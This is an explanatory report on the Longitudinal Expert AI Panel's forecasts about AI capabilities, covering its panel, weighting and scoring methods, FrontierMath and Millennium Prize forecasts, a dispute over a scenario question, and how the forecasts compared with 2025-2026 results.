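# What the LEAP expert panel forecast about AI capabilities and benchmarks

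## Who forecasts in LEAP and how to read the numbers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey that asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the US public for numerical predictions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it roughly monthly for at least three years. Each round, called a wave, has five or six questions. Some are about investment, adoption or social effects. Others are about what AI systems can do, including how they score on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), whether they can contribute to research mathematics, how long a task they can finish alone, and when they might match people across most kinds of work. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing.

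Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe LEAP's method and report its first three waves. They argue that a new survey was needed because most older ones polled authors at computer science and machine learning conferences, and only once. Many of the older questions also lacked firm rules for judging forecasts later, and respondents earned the same however accurate they were. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, sets the rules in advance and rewards accuracy. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and the donor Craig Falls supported the research.

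Forecasts about capabilities come mainly from four of the waves. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held Wave 1, on the general pace of AI progress, in the summer of 2025. Wave 2, on AI in science and medicine, ran from August 18 to September 15, according to FRI's *Wave 2* (2025). FRI finished Wave 3, on adoption and social effects, before the paper came out on November 10. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* dates Wave 4, on AI research and development, to November 20 to December 20, 2025. Waves 5 to 7 covered security and geopolitics, robotics, and the economic effects of AI. Wave 8 returned to general AI, ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and was the first to repeat a Wave 1 question, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Wave 9 was about risks. Wave 10, on the benefits of AI, ran from June 16 to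 July 7, 2026, according to FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. FRI appears to have published no later wave as of early December 2026.

### The panel

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one wave: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Participation varies by wave, and 277 experts took part in Wave 2. More than half of the computer scientists and 54 of the 68 economists are professors. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy specialists come largely from think tanks and research organizations such as Brookings, RAND and Epoch AI.

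FRI aimed to recruit the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so the panel is not a random sample of everyone who works on AI. In computer science, it invited highly cited authors and lead authors on the best-reviewed papers at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The economists include authors on technology and growth, members of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and people who attended conferences on the economics of AI. In industry, FRI looked for contributors to leading models and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. It picked policy researchers from the staff pages of think tanks and added honorees from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. It also asked each invitee to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which brought in 172 more names.

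Most of the people invited never took part. The paper's counts imply response rates of about 11% from the full policy list, between 8% and 9% from the computer science and economics lists, and only 3.5% from industry, where 57 of 1,640 people completed a survey. The panel has more than 57 industry members because FRI reclassified people by their current job once they enrolled. With response rates this low, the people who answered may hold different views from those who did not.

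Murphy and colleagues found two clear differences between respondents and invitees. People with ties to Effective Altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of invitees. This movement tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, and concern about AI risk is common within it. FRI defined the category broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk and anyone whose employer has had funding ties to the movement. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The two groups differed much less in experience and academic prominence.

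To correct for this, FRI uses raking, the usual method in opinion polling. It adjusts each respondent's weight so that the sample matches the original invitation list on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them. The characteristics are age, gender, continent, education, years of experience, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top lab. The four professional groups are weighted equally. For Wave 1, raking lowered the Effective Altruism share to 12% and raised the lab share to 16%.

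The headline results barely moved. That fits the paper's finding that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts, so shifting weight among those groups could not have moved the medians far. But raking uses the lab employees who answered to represent those who did not. If the researchers who ignore surveys know or believe something different, reweighting can't correct for that.

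Two other groups, superforecasters and members of the public, answer the same questions. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. FRI invited 67, and 60 took part. They contribute forecasting skill more than knowledge of AI. In the first three waves, they spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public. The roughly 1,400 members of the public are mostly people who had worked hard on earlier FRI studies, and FRI weights them to match the US population on age, income, party and other traits. Even after weighting, they are probably more attentive than the average American.

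On questions where a higher or lower number clearly means more AI progress, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts from the first three waves. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and leaned slightly toward less progress when they disagreed.

### Payment and accuracy prizes

An expert who completes every survey in a year receives $2,000, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters get half that, and members of the public get $8 a survey. FRI also offers prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued rationales. Human and AI judges grade the rationales by criteria that FRI keeps private so that forecasters can't tailor their rationales to them.

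The accuracy prizes rely on proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give forecasters the best expected score for stating what they really believe. The simplest is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a panelist believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability r, the expected score is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which is lowest at r = 0.7. Raising the answer to sound bold, or lowering it to sound careful, worsens the expected score. Similar rules exist for percentiles. For a 25th percentile forecast, for instance, a rule can penalize each point of error three times as heavily when the outcome falls below the forecast as when it lands above. Under that rule, panelists again get the best expected score by reporting the 25th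 percentile they actually believe.

All of this works best for questions that resolve soon, because nobody can check a forecast for 2040 against data before 2040. FRI plans to ask about both near and distant dates, find out who does well on the near ones, and see what those people expect in the long run. It can't assume that accuracy over one year carries over to fifteen, but it hopes to learn whether it does.

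### Types of question

LEAP asks for forecasts in three forms. Some questions take a single probability, such as the chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by a given date. Others take a quantile forecast, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of some quantity. For FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, panelists gave these three percentiles for the best score any model would reach by the end of each year in question. A panelist whose 25th percentile is 60% thinks there is a one in four chance that the best score will be 60% or lower. The third form is a point estimate, a single best guess that doesn't show how sure the panelist is.

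Quantile forecasts show both how much panelists differ and how unsure each of them is, while single probabilities and point estimates show only how much they differ. FRI normally reports the median answer, but it uses the average when panelists divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians would not generally add up to 100%.

Every question also needs a resolution, a decision on what the true answer was. FRI resolves many questions with outside data, such as a benchmark's published scores, and others by asking the panel. In Wave 2, for example, experts forecast what percentage of LEAP's expert panelists would agree, by the end of 2030, that various shortcomings were serious limits of the best AI systems. In Wave 8, FRI asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, and for the year this would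 happen.

Questions settled by a panel vote can cover things that no dataset records, but the forecasts are then about the panel's opinion. Someone who expects general AI in 2035, but also expects colleagues to take five years to admit it, should answer 2040. The result could also shift if the panel's membership changes. These questions are also easy to misreport. FRI reworded its account of one from Wave 1 after a reader objected that it had presented expected vote shares as probabilities.

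### Reading a forecast: work hours and generative AI

Murphy and colleagues explain their statistics using a non-benchmark question about what share of all US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Each expert gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. The paper uses these answers to derive several figures that look similar but mean different things.

| Figure | Result for 2030 | Where it comes from |
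|---|---|---|
| Median expert forecast | 18% | The middle value of all the experts' 50th percentiles |
| Interquartile range (IQR) | 9% to 30% | The range holding the middle half of those 50th percentiles |
| Median 25th and 75th percentile forecasts | 9% and 28% | The middle value of all the 25th percentiles, and of all the 75th percentiles |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | The 25th and 75th percentiles after merging every expert's distribution |

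The medians don't represent any one expert's views across questions, because the expert in the middle on this question may be at the edge on the next. When the panelists answered, FRI showed them a recent level of 2%, from an early version of a study of AI use at work. A later version put the figure for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the paper uses the midpoint, 4.1%, when it describes the forecast of 18% as more than a fourfold rise. From the 2% the panelists saw, it is a ninefold rise.

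The IQR measures only how much the experts disagreed with each other. A quarter of them put their central estimate at 9% or below, and a quarter put it at 30% or above. If every expert had been very unsure but had given the same central estimate, the IQR would have been zero.

The 9% and 28% in the third row better show how unsure a typical expert is. In FRI's wording, the median expert gives a 25% chance that the share will be 9% or lower, and a 25% chance that it will exceed 28%. The two figures may come from different people, which is one reason Murphy and colleagues warn against reading them as an ordinary confidence interval. The 9% also appears in the IQR by coincidence, but there it is the best guess of a fairly skeptical expert rather than the low-end guess of a typical one.

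The pooled distribution combines the two kinds of spread. FRI fits a probability curve to each expert's three percentiles and then merges the curves. This is like picking an expert at random, drawing one possible outcome from that expert's curve, and repeating the process thousands of times. Half of the draws would fall between 7.3% and 34.6%. This range is wider than the others at both ends because it includes the low outcomes that skeptics consider possible and the high outcomes that enthusiasts consider possible.

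How much of that width is personal uncertainty, and how much is disagreement? The law of total variance gives an exact split. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for a pooled distribution

Var(X) = E[Var(X | expert)] + Var(E[X | expert]).

The first term is the average of the experts' own variances. The second is the variance of their means, which measures how far apart the experts are. In an invented panel of two, one member expects 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the other expects 30% with a standard deviation of 15. Their own variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means each lie 10 points from the joint mean of 20%, so the variance of their means is 100. The total variance is 225, of which 56% is uncertainty within each person and 44% is disagreement between them.

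The real panel is close to that. For 2030, the pooled standard deviation is 22 points, with 53% of the variance coming from individual uncertainty and 47% from disagreement. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 points within a typical expert's forecast and about 15 points between the experts' means. So a reader who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range of outcomes.

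The split between individual uncertainty and disagreement among forecasters depends on the forecast horizon. For the end of 2025, the pooled standard deviation on this question was only 5.7 points, and individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variance. Uncertainty and disagreement both grow at longer horizons, but disagreement grows faster. Across all the questions in the first three waves that allow the calculation, disagreement accounts for 51% of the variance.

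These percentages are less reliable than the raw medians and quartiles. Three percentiles give little information about the extremes of a person's beliefs, so the shape of the tails depends on the curve FRI chose to fit. Variance is especially sensitive to the tails because it squares distances from the mean. The pooled distribution is also not necessarily the most accurate forecast one could make from the panel's answers. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier statistical work showing that combining individually well-calibrated forecasts can produce a miscalibrated one, with events happening more or less often than the stated probabilities.

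## Summer 2025: the FrontierMath benchmark and the pace of AI progress to 2030

Wave 1 opened with a question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. Specialists wrote the problems, which span most major branches of mathematics and typically take an expert hours or days to solve. Epoch keeps the problems unpublished. A computer can check the answers, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a reserved set of 50.

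FRI asked for the highest score that any AI model would reach on Tiers 1 to 3 by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. A quarter of the problems are in Tier 1, at the level of the hardest undergraduate and olympiad mathematics. Half are in Tier 2, which requires a serious graduate background, and a quarter are in Tier 3, which requires a specialist in the relevant field. Epoch was then adding a Tier 4, with problems that could take an expert weeks or months, but FRI excluded it.

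Panelists saw a baseline of 19%, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini model in April 2025. They also saw that an earlier model, o3-mini, had scored 15.6%, 6.8% and 5.8% on the three tiers. Weighted by tier size, those scores average about 9%. For a human comparison, Murphy and colleagues cite a contest that Epoch held at MIT. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams with internet access, had four and a half hours to work on 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19%, and the eight teams together solved 35%. Few specialists took part, and Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline.

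Under its rules, FRI settles the question using Epoch's published score once FRI's staff have confirmed it. If Epoch changed the problems, other than by adding Tier 4, FRI would pay Epoch or another contractor to test leading models on the April 2025 version. If that was impossible, or if nobody had reported a score for a year because models had saturated the benchmark, FRI would settle the question with at least three outside experts. FRI could also adjust or reject a score if a model had been trained on the problems.

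### FrontierMath forecasts

| Group | By the end of | Median forecast | IQR | Median 25th and 75th percentile forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2025 | 31% | 27.3% to 37.5% | 23.3% and 41.3% |
| Experts | 2027 | 55% | 41.3% to 70% | 38% and 70% |
| Experts | 2030 | 75% | 60% to 90% | 51.6% and 93% |
| Public | 2025 | 27% | 22% to 35% | 20% and 35% |
| Public | 2027 | 38% | 28% to 50% | 28% and 50% |
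| Public | 2030 | 50% | 35% to 70% | 36% and 65% |

Superforecasters gave much the same answers as the experts. The public expected far less progress, and its median for 2030 was lower than the experts' median for 2027.

FRI counts a score of 90% as saturation. 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected models to reach it by the end of 2030. Many people answer in round numbers, so FRI averaged the share of experts whose central estimate was at least 90% and the share whose estimate was above 90%. The 23% is a share of experts, and the median expert's probability of saturation was probably a little higher, since that expert gave a one in four chance of a score above 93%.

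The medians also imply a slowdown. They rise by 12 points in the eight and a half months after the baseline, by 24 points over the next two years, and by 20 points over the three years after that. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor each year. A rise from 19% to 31% by the end of 2025 multiplies the odds by about 2.5 per year. At that rate, and with a ceiling of 100%, the score would reach about 74% by the end of 2027 and 98% by the end of 2030, compared with median expert forecasts of 55% and 75%.

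### Reasons for high and low forecasts

Forecasters on both sides used the S-curve to support their forecasts. Those with high forecasts argued that gains would speed up as scores neared 50%, where a logistic curve is steepest, while those with low forecasts thought the fastest gains were already over. With a ceiling of 100%, a score of 19% is still on the accelerating part of the curve, so the low forecasts make sense only if the ceiling was much lower or if progress would not follow such a curve.

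The optimists pointed to rapid gains on other benchmarks that had seemed hard. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score went from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from the mid-30s to above 80%. One skeptic replied that many older benchmarks were designed to be just within reach of existing models, while FrontierMath was meant to be at the limit of what people can write. If so, the speed at which models beat the older tests was a poor guide to progress on FrontierMath.

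The two sides also disagreed about what language models can learn. One optimist argued that mathematics suits them because it fits well into text and has checkable answers, so it is easy to reward a model for solving a problem. Optimists expected the labs to generate as much synthetic training data as they needed. A mathematician on the panel thought that advanced work takes a conceptual creativity that can't come from patterns in language. Another skeptic thought the right data was scarce, because most of what was available was synthetic or shallow and few texts showed how mathematicians reason through a hard problem.

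Using more computing power when a model answers, known as inference or test-time compute, offered a quicker route to higher scores. Models that reason at length before answering were still new in mid-2025, and one expert thought o3 or o4-mini could already score well over 30% with enough compute. Many of the experts who gave low forecasts doubted that extra compute could make up for basic limits in the models' design.

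Forecasters disagreed partly about whether the AI labs would keep working on mathematics. Those who expected high scores thought the labs would, for prestige and because mathematics is valuable for research. A skeptic wrote that the score after 2028 would depend entirely on whether the labs still found the benchmark economically useful.

### FrontierMath scores since the survey

In August 2025, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29%, which was still the best result when FRI released its paper on November 10. The median expert forecast for the end of the year was only slightly higher, at 31%, but Epoch AI puts the end-of-year score at 40.7%. That figure should settle the first part of LEAP's question, since FRI's rules rely on Epoch's scores.

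More than three-quarters of the experts gave central estimates below the actual result of 40.7%. The result was just inside the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3%, so a typical expert would have considered it high but not shocking. It was well above the public's 75th percentile of 35%. One result is not enough to tell whether the experts' ranges were too narrow.

Participants in the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey came closer, with a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey around the end of 2024 and recruited the 421 participants mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, generally five years or less, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI Digest also gave a higher current score, 24%, after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. LEAP's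 panelists saw 19% half a year later, which was the best result in Epoch's own tests.

The AI Digest group was less accurate on some other benchmarks. It underestimated the result on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual), and overestimated the result on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate overall. The group's near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence that enthusiasts in general forecast better than LEAP's experts.

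In 2026, scores rose much faster than LEAP's experts had expected. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 in Epoch's tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The model led the leaderboard on June 12, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), whereas the median expert had expected a score of 75% four and a half years later. Newer models have very probably scored higher still. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the harder Tier 4 for a model released by September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that this model set a new high on Epoch's combined mathematics index.

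However, the 87% comes from a corrected version of the benchmark. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. By then, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all models and attempts, and Epoch judged about 20% to be out of reach. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The second version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 295 in Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some of the problems that had seemed too hard for the models probably contained errors.

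This matters for how FRI settles the 2027 and 2030 parts of the question, because its rules call for a test on the April 2025 problems. If a third of those have fatal errors, a model that solved every sound problem would score only about 67%, below the 75% that the median expert forecast for 2030. Models passed 75% on the corrected version by June 2026. If FRI can't arrange a test on the original problems, outside experts could decide how the question resolves. Whatever FRI decides, most of the panel underestimated how soon models would solve problems of this kind.

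### Three scenarios for 2030

In another Wave 1 question, FRI asked about overall AI progress. It described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match for reality. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if a system has it at no more than the 2025 cost of a human professional's time and is generally at least as reliable as that professional.

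| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can do about half of eight-hour jobs | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make quick but incremental advances | AI researchers cut years of work to days, weeks or months |
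| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis can go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |
| Home robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with some help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and can fix the plumbing |

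On average, experts expected 28% of the panel to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress, which leaves about half for moderate progress. Superforecasters expected only 14% to choose rapid progress. The public expected 26%, one of the few cases in which it expected faster progress than the experts did.

People who expected many votes for rapid progress pointed to steady gains from larger models and more data, the growing length of tasks that AI could complete, and the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Those who expected slow progress doubted that language models could advance that far without a fundamentally new approach, and some thought that energy would run short. One called the rapid scenario "unhinged." The most common doubt was about robotics. One roboticist argued that sensors and communication delays would limit robots however good their software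 became. Doubts about robotics count heavily against the rapid scenario because an AI that could outdo every programmer and scientist but couldn't wash dishes would match only part of it.

Other skeptics argued that major systems take longer than four or five years to change. That is a better argument against rapid adoption than against rapid progress in capabilities, which is what FRI had asked about.

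### The contrast with AI company leaders

Murphy and colleagues used the 23% to argue that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI thought it nearly certain that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

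The paper sums up the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. That doesn't fit Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years (2030 to 2035), possibly toward the lower end. The leaders' predictions are also only loosely comparable with LEAP's forecasts, because the leaders were mostly talking about intelligence, while FRI's rapid scenario includes household plumbing and off-road driving. Someone could agree with Altman about AGI and still expect few votes for rapid progress in 2030. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions.

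### The dispute over the 23%

The first version of the paper also reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, but FRI had not asked for a probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that panelists had instead forecast a share of votes. The blogger titotal then explained the difference in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

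Suppose that p is the chance of a world in which progress looks rapid, h is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in that world, and l is the share that would choose it otherwise. The expected share is

p × h + (1 − p) × l.

A panelist who sees a 5% chance of a world where 60% of the panel picks "rapid," and expects 20% to pick it otherwise, should expect a share of 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20% = 22%. Reporting that answer as a probability would overstate the panelist's belief in rapid progress more than fourfold. Another panelist would also answer 22% if they saw a 22% chance of progress so obvious that everyone votes "rapid," and expected no one to vote for it otherwise. The answer alone doesn't reveal the probability a panelist assigns to rapid progress, because the vote shares they expect with and without it are also unknown.

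The best answer also depends on how FRI scores it. If FRI penalizes the square of the error, the first panelist does best by giving the average, 22%. If it penalizes the size of the error, the best answer is 20%, the share in the much more likely world. FRI uses squared error, according to titotal, who doubted that many people worked this out in the middle of a survey. The question and its scenarios ran three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what FRI was asking. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said afterward that he had misread it. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities after all, and nobody can tell which.

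Bouchard also objected that panelists had to choose the closest of three scenarios, so a vote for one doesn't mean that its description came true. Even the slow scenario seemed ambitious to Bouchard because it includes robots that do some household chores by 2030, while forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. A panelist who expected AI to stall completely would still have to count that outcome as slow progress. FRI had told panelists that reasonable people might disagree with its descriptions and asked them to choose the best overall match.

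After discussing the criticism with titotal, FRI corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. FRI defended the question itself on the grounds that, although people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, FRI can count panelists' votes and reward accurate forecasts of them. Ezra Karger, a coauthor, added that even an expert who would call any outcome rapid can usefully forecast what other experts will say. In titotal's view, a single question can't separate what people believe about AI from what they believe about the panel. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks panelists vote at random.

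Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the paper's main findings, each of which is supported by several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the results. The experts' views still contrast with those of the company leaders, but less strongly. Nine in ten experts expected no more than half of the panel to choose rapid progress. If many of them had believed in something like the rapid scenario by 2030, and had trusted their colleagues to recognize it, more would have given higher numbers.

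To fix this, titotal suggested asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, and adding questions that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score, such as the probability that each scenario would get the most votes. FRI came close to the second suggestion in its Wave 8 question on AGI, which asked for the probability of a majority vote rather than an expected share of votes.

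## August and September 2025: AI in mathematics research and science

In Wave 2, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about math problems that nobody had solved, unlike FrontierMath problems, whose writers know the answers in advance. It also asked about AI's role in other sciences. The respondents were 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The first question was whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002. The six unsolved problems were the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, the Navier–Stokes problem, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills mass gap.

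### Millennium Prize forecasts

| By the end of | Median expert forecast | IQR | 90th percentile of expert forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 44.5% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 65.4% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 95% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed most about 2040, for which a tenth of them still gave a chance of 10% or less.

According to Murphy and colleagues, the question resolves "Yes" on "credible reports by [the Clay Mathematics Institute] that a solution has been found," either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. To decide whether the help was substantial, FRI will consult five mathematicians who specialize in the problem's field. A majority must agree that AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI." Without a credible report from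 the institute, the question resolves "No."

Panelists with high forecasts relied heavily on a statement by Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might finish within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes and described a team of 20 that had worked on it for three years. Panelists with low forecasts mostly ignored his claim or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them cited Clay's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious on these problems.

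The optimists also cited AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A mathematician on the panel replied that gifted students at the olympiad have an afternoon to apply known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career and remain unsolved. Others noted that models still solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, which seemed a closer comparison to a Millennium problem.

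As with FrontierMath, forecasters disagreed about whether language models can have new ideas. Optimists thought that steady improvement would be enough, especially if models worked with mathematicians and with tools such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Skeptics doubted this, and several expected that AI would first need an entirely different architecture. One said that reinforcement learning needs problems where good answers can be rewarded, and that it might not carry a model past the best human experts. Another saw little commercial reason to build such a system.

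Many skeptics also argued from history, but the historical rate of solutions depends on the starting date. One solution in the 25 years since Clay announced the prizes would suggest about a 46% chance of another by 2040. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, thought this was the wrong way to count because the problems were about 100 years old on average. One solution in 700 problem-years gives about a 12% chance that anyone, with or without AI, would solve one of the other six by 2040.

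### Dan Mayland's forecast

Mayland explains his forecasts of 2%, 40% and 80% in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He took "solved" to mean that Clay had accepted the solution, so he first looked up Clay's rules and found that at least two years must pass between publication and acceptance. A solution would count for 2027 only if someone published it by the end of 2025 and Clay approved it almost as soon as the two years were over, so his forecast for 2027 was close to zero.

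Mayland's forecast for 2030 depended most on whether he thought Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was exaggerating, because he couldn't judge the mathematics himself. He was also unsure how much he could learn from benchmarks. He kept in mind Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. A problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for a century might be less difficult for AI than it looked. He gave 80% for 2040 because he saw a good chance of very powerful AI by then.

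He then did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He decided he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it. His 40% for 2030 was about twice the median forecast for both experts and superforecasters. He suspected that some of them had never seen Hassabis's statement, or had lowered their forecasts because of Clay's rules.

### The proofs of 2026

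On September 8, 2026, less than a year after Wave 2 closed, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's result shows that a flow can "blow up," according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

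OpenAI's proof involves a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem description allows. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger solution (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Their proof, which also relied heavily on AI, needs no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month. Live Science reported in September 2026 that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

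Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It holds that all of the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, which tightly limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude," Anthropic's language model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

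He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *No. 035* (2026). A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). They had confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly and that dozens of people could compile the code. Two independent tools showed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the reasoning.

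OpenAI's agents did the mathematics on Navier–Stokes largely by themselves, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. Alpöge says that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

Hassabis picked the right problem and his forecast was only about two months too early, although a rival company solved it first. The skeptics who expected AI to need a new architecture were wrong, since Claude is a language model. Its work with Alpöge and Lean is close to what the optimists had described.

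### How the question could resolve

LEAP's question depends on what Clay reports, so none of this settles it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal of worldwide standing. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. Clay then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people to examine it. Even if a qualifying journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, Clay could not award the prize before September 2028. The earliest date for the Riemann hypothesis would be November 2028. If "solved" means that Clay has awarded the prize, the 2027 question will resolve "No" unless Clay changes its rules.

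But FRI's rule requires a credible report that someone has found a solution and doesn't mention the prize. Clay could make such a report at any time. FRI's background text lists the Poincaré conjecture as solved in 2002, more than seven years before Clay awarded that prize. On this reading, a clear statement from Clay by the end of 2027 would be enough if the result also met the test for AI's contribution.

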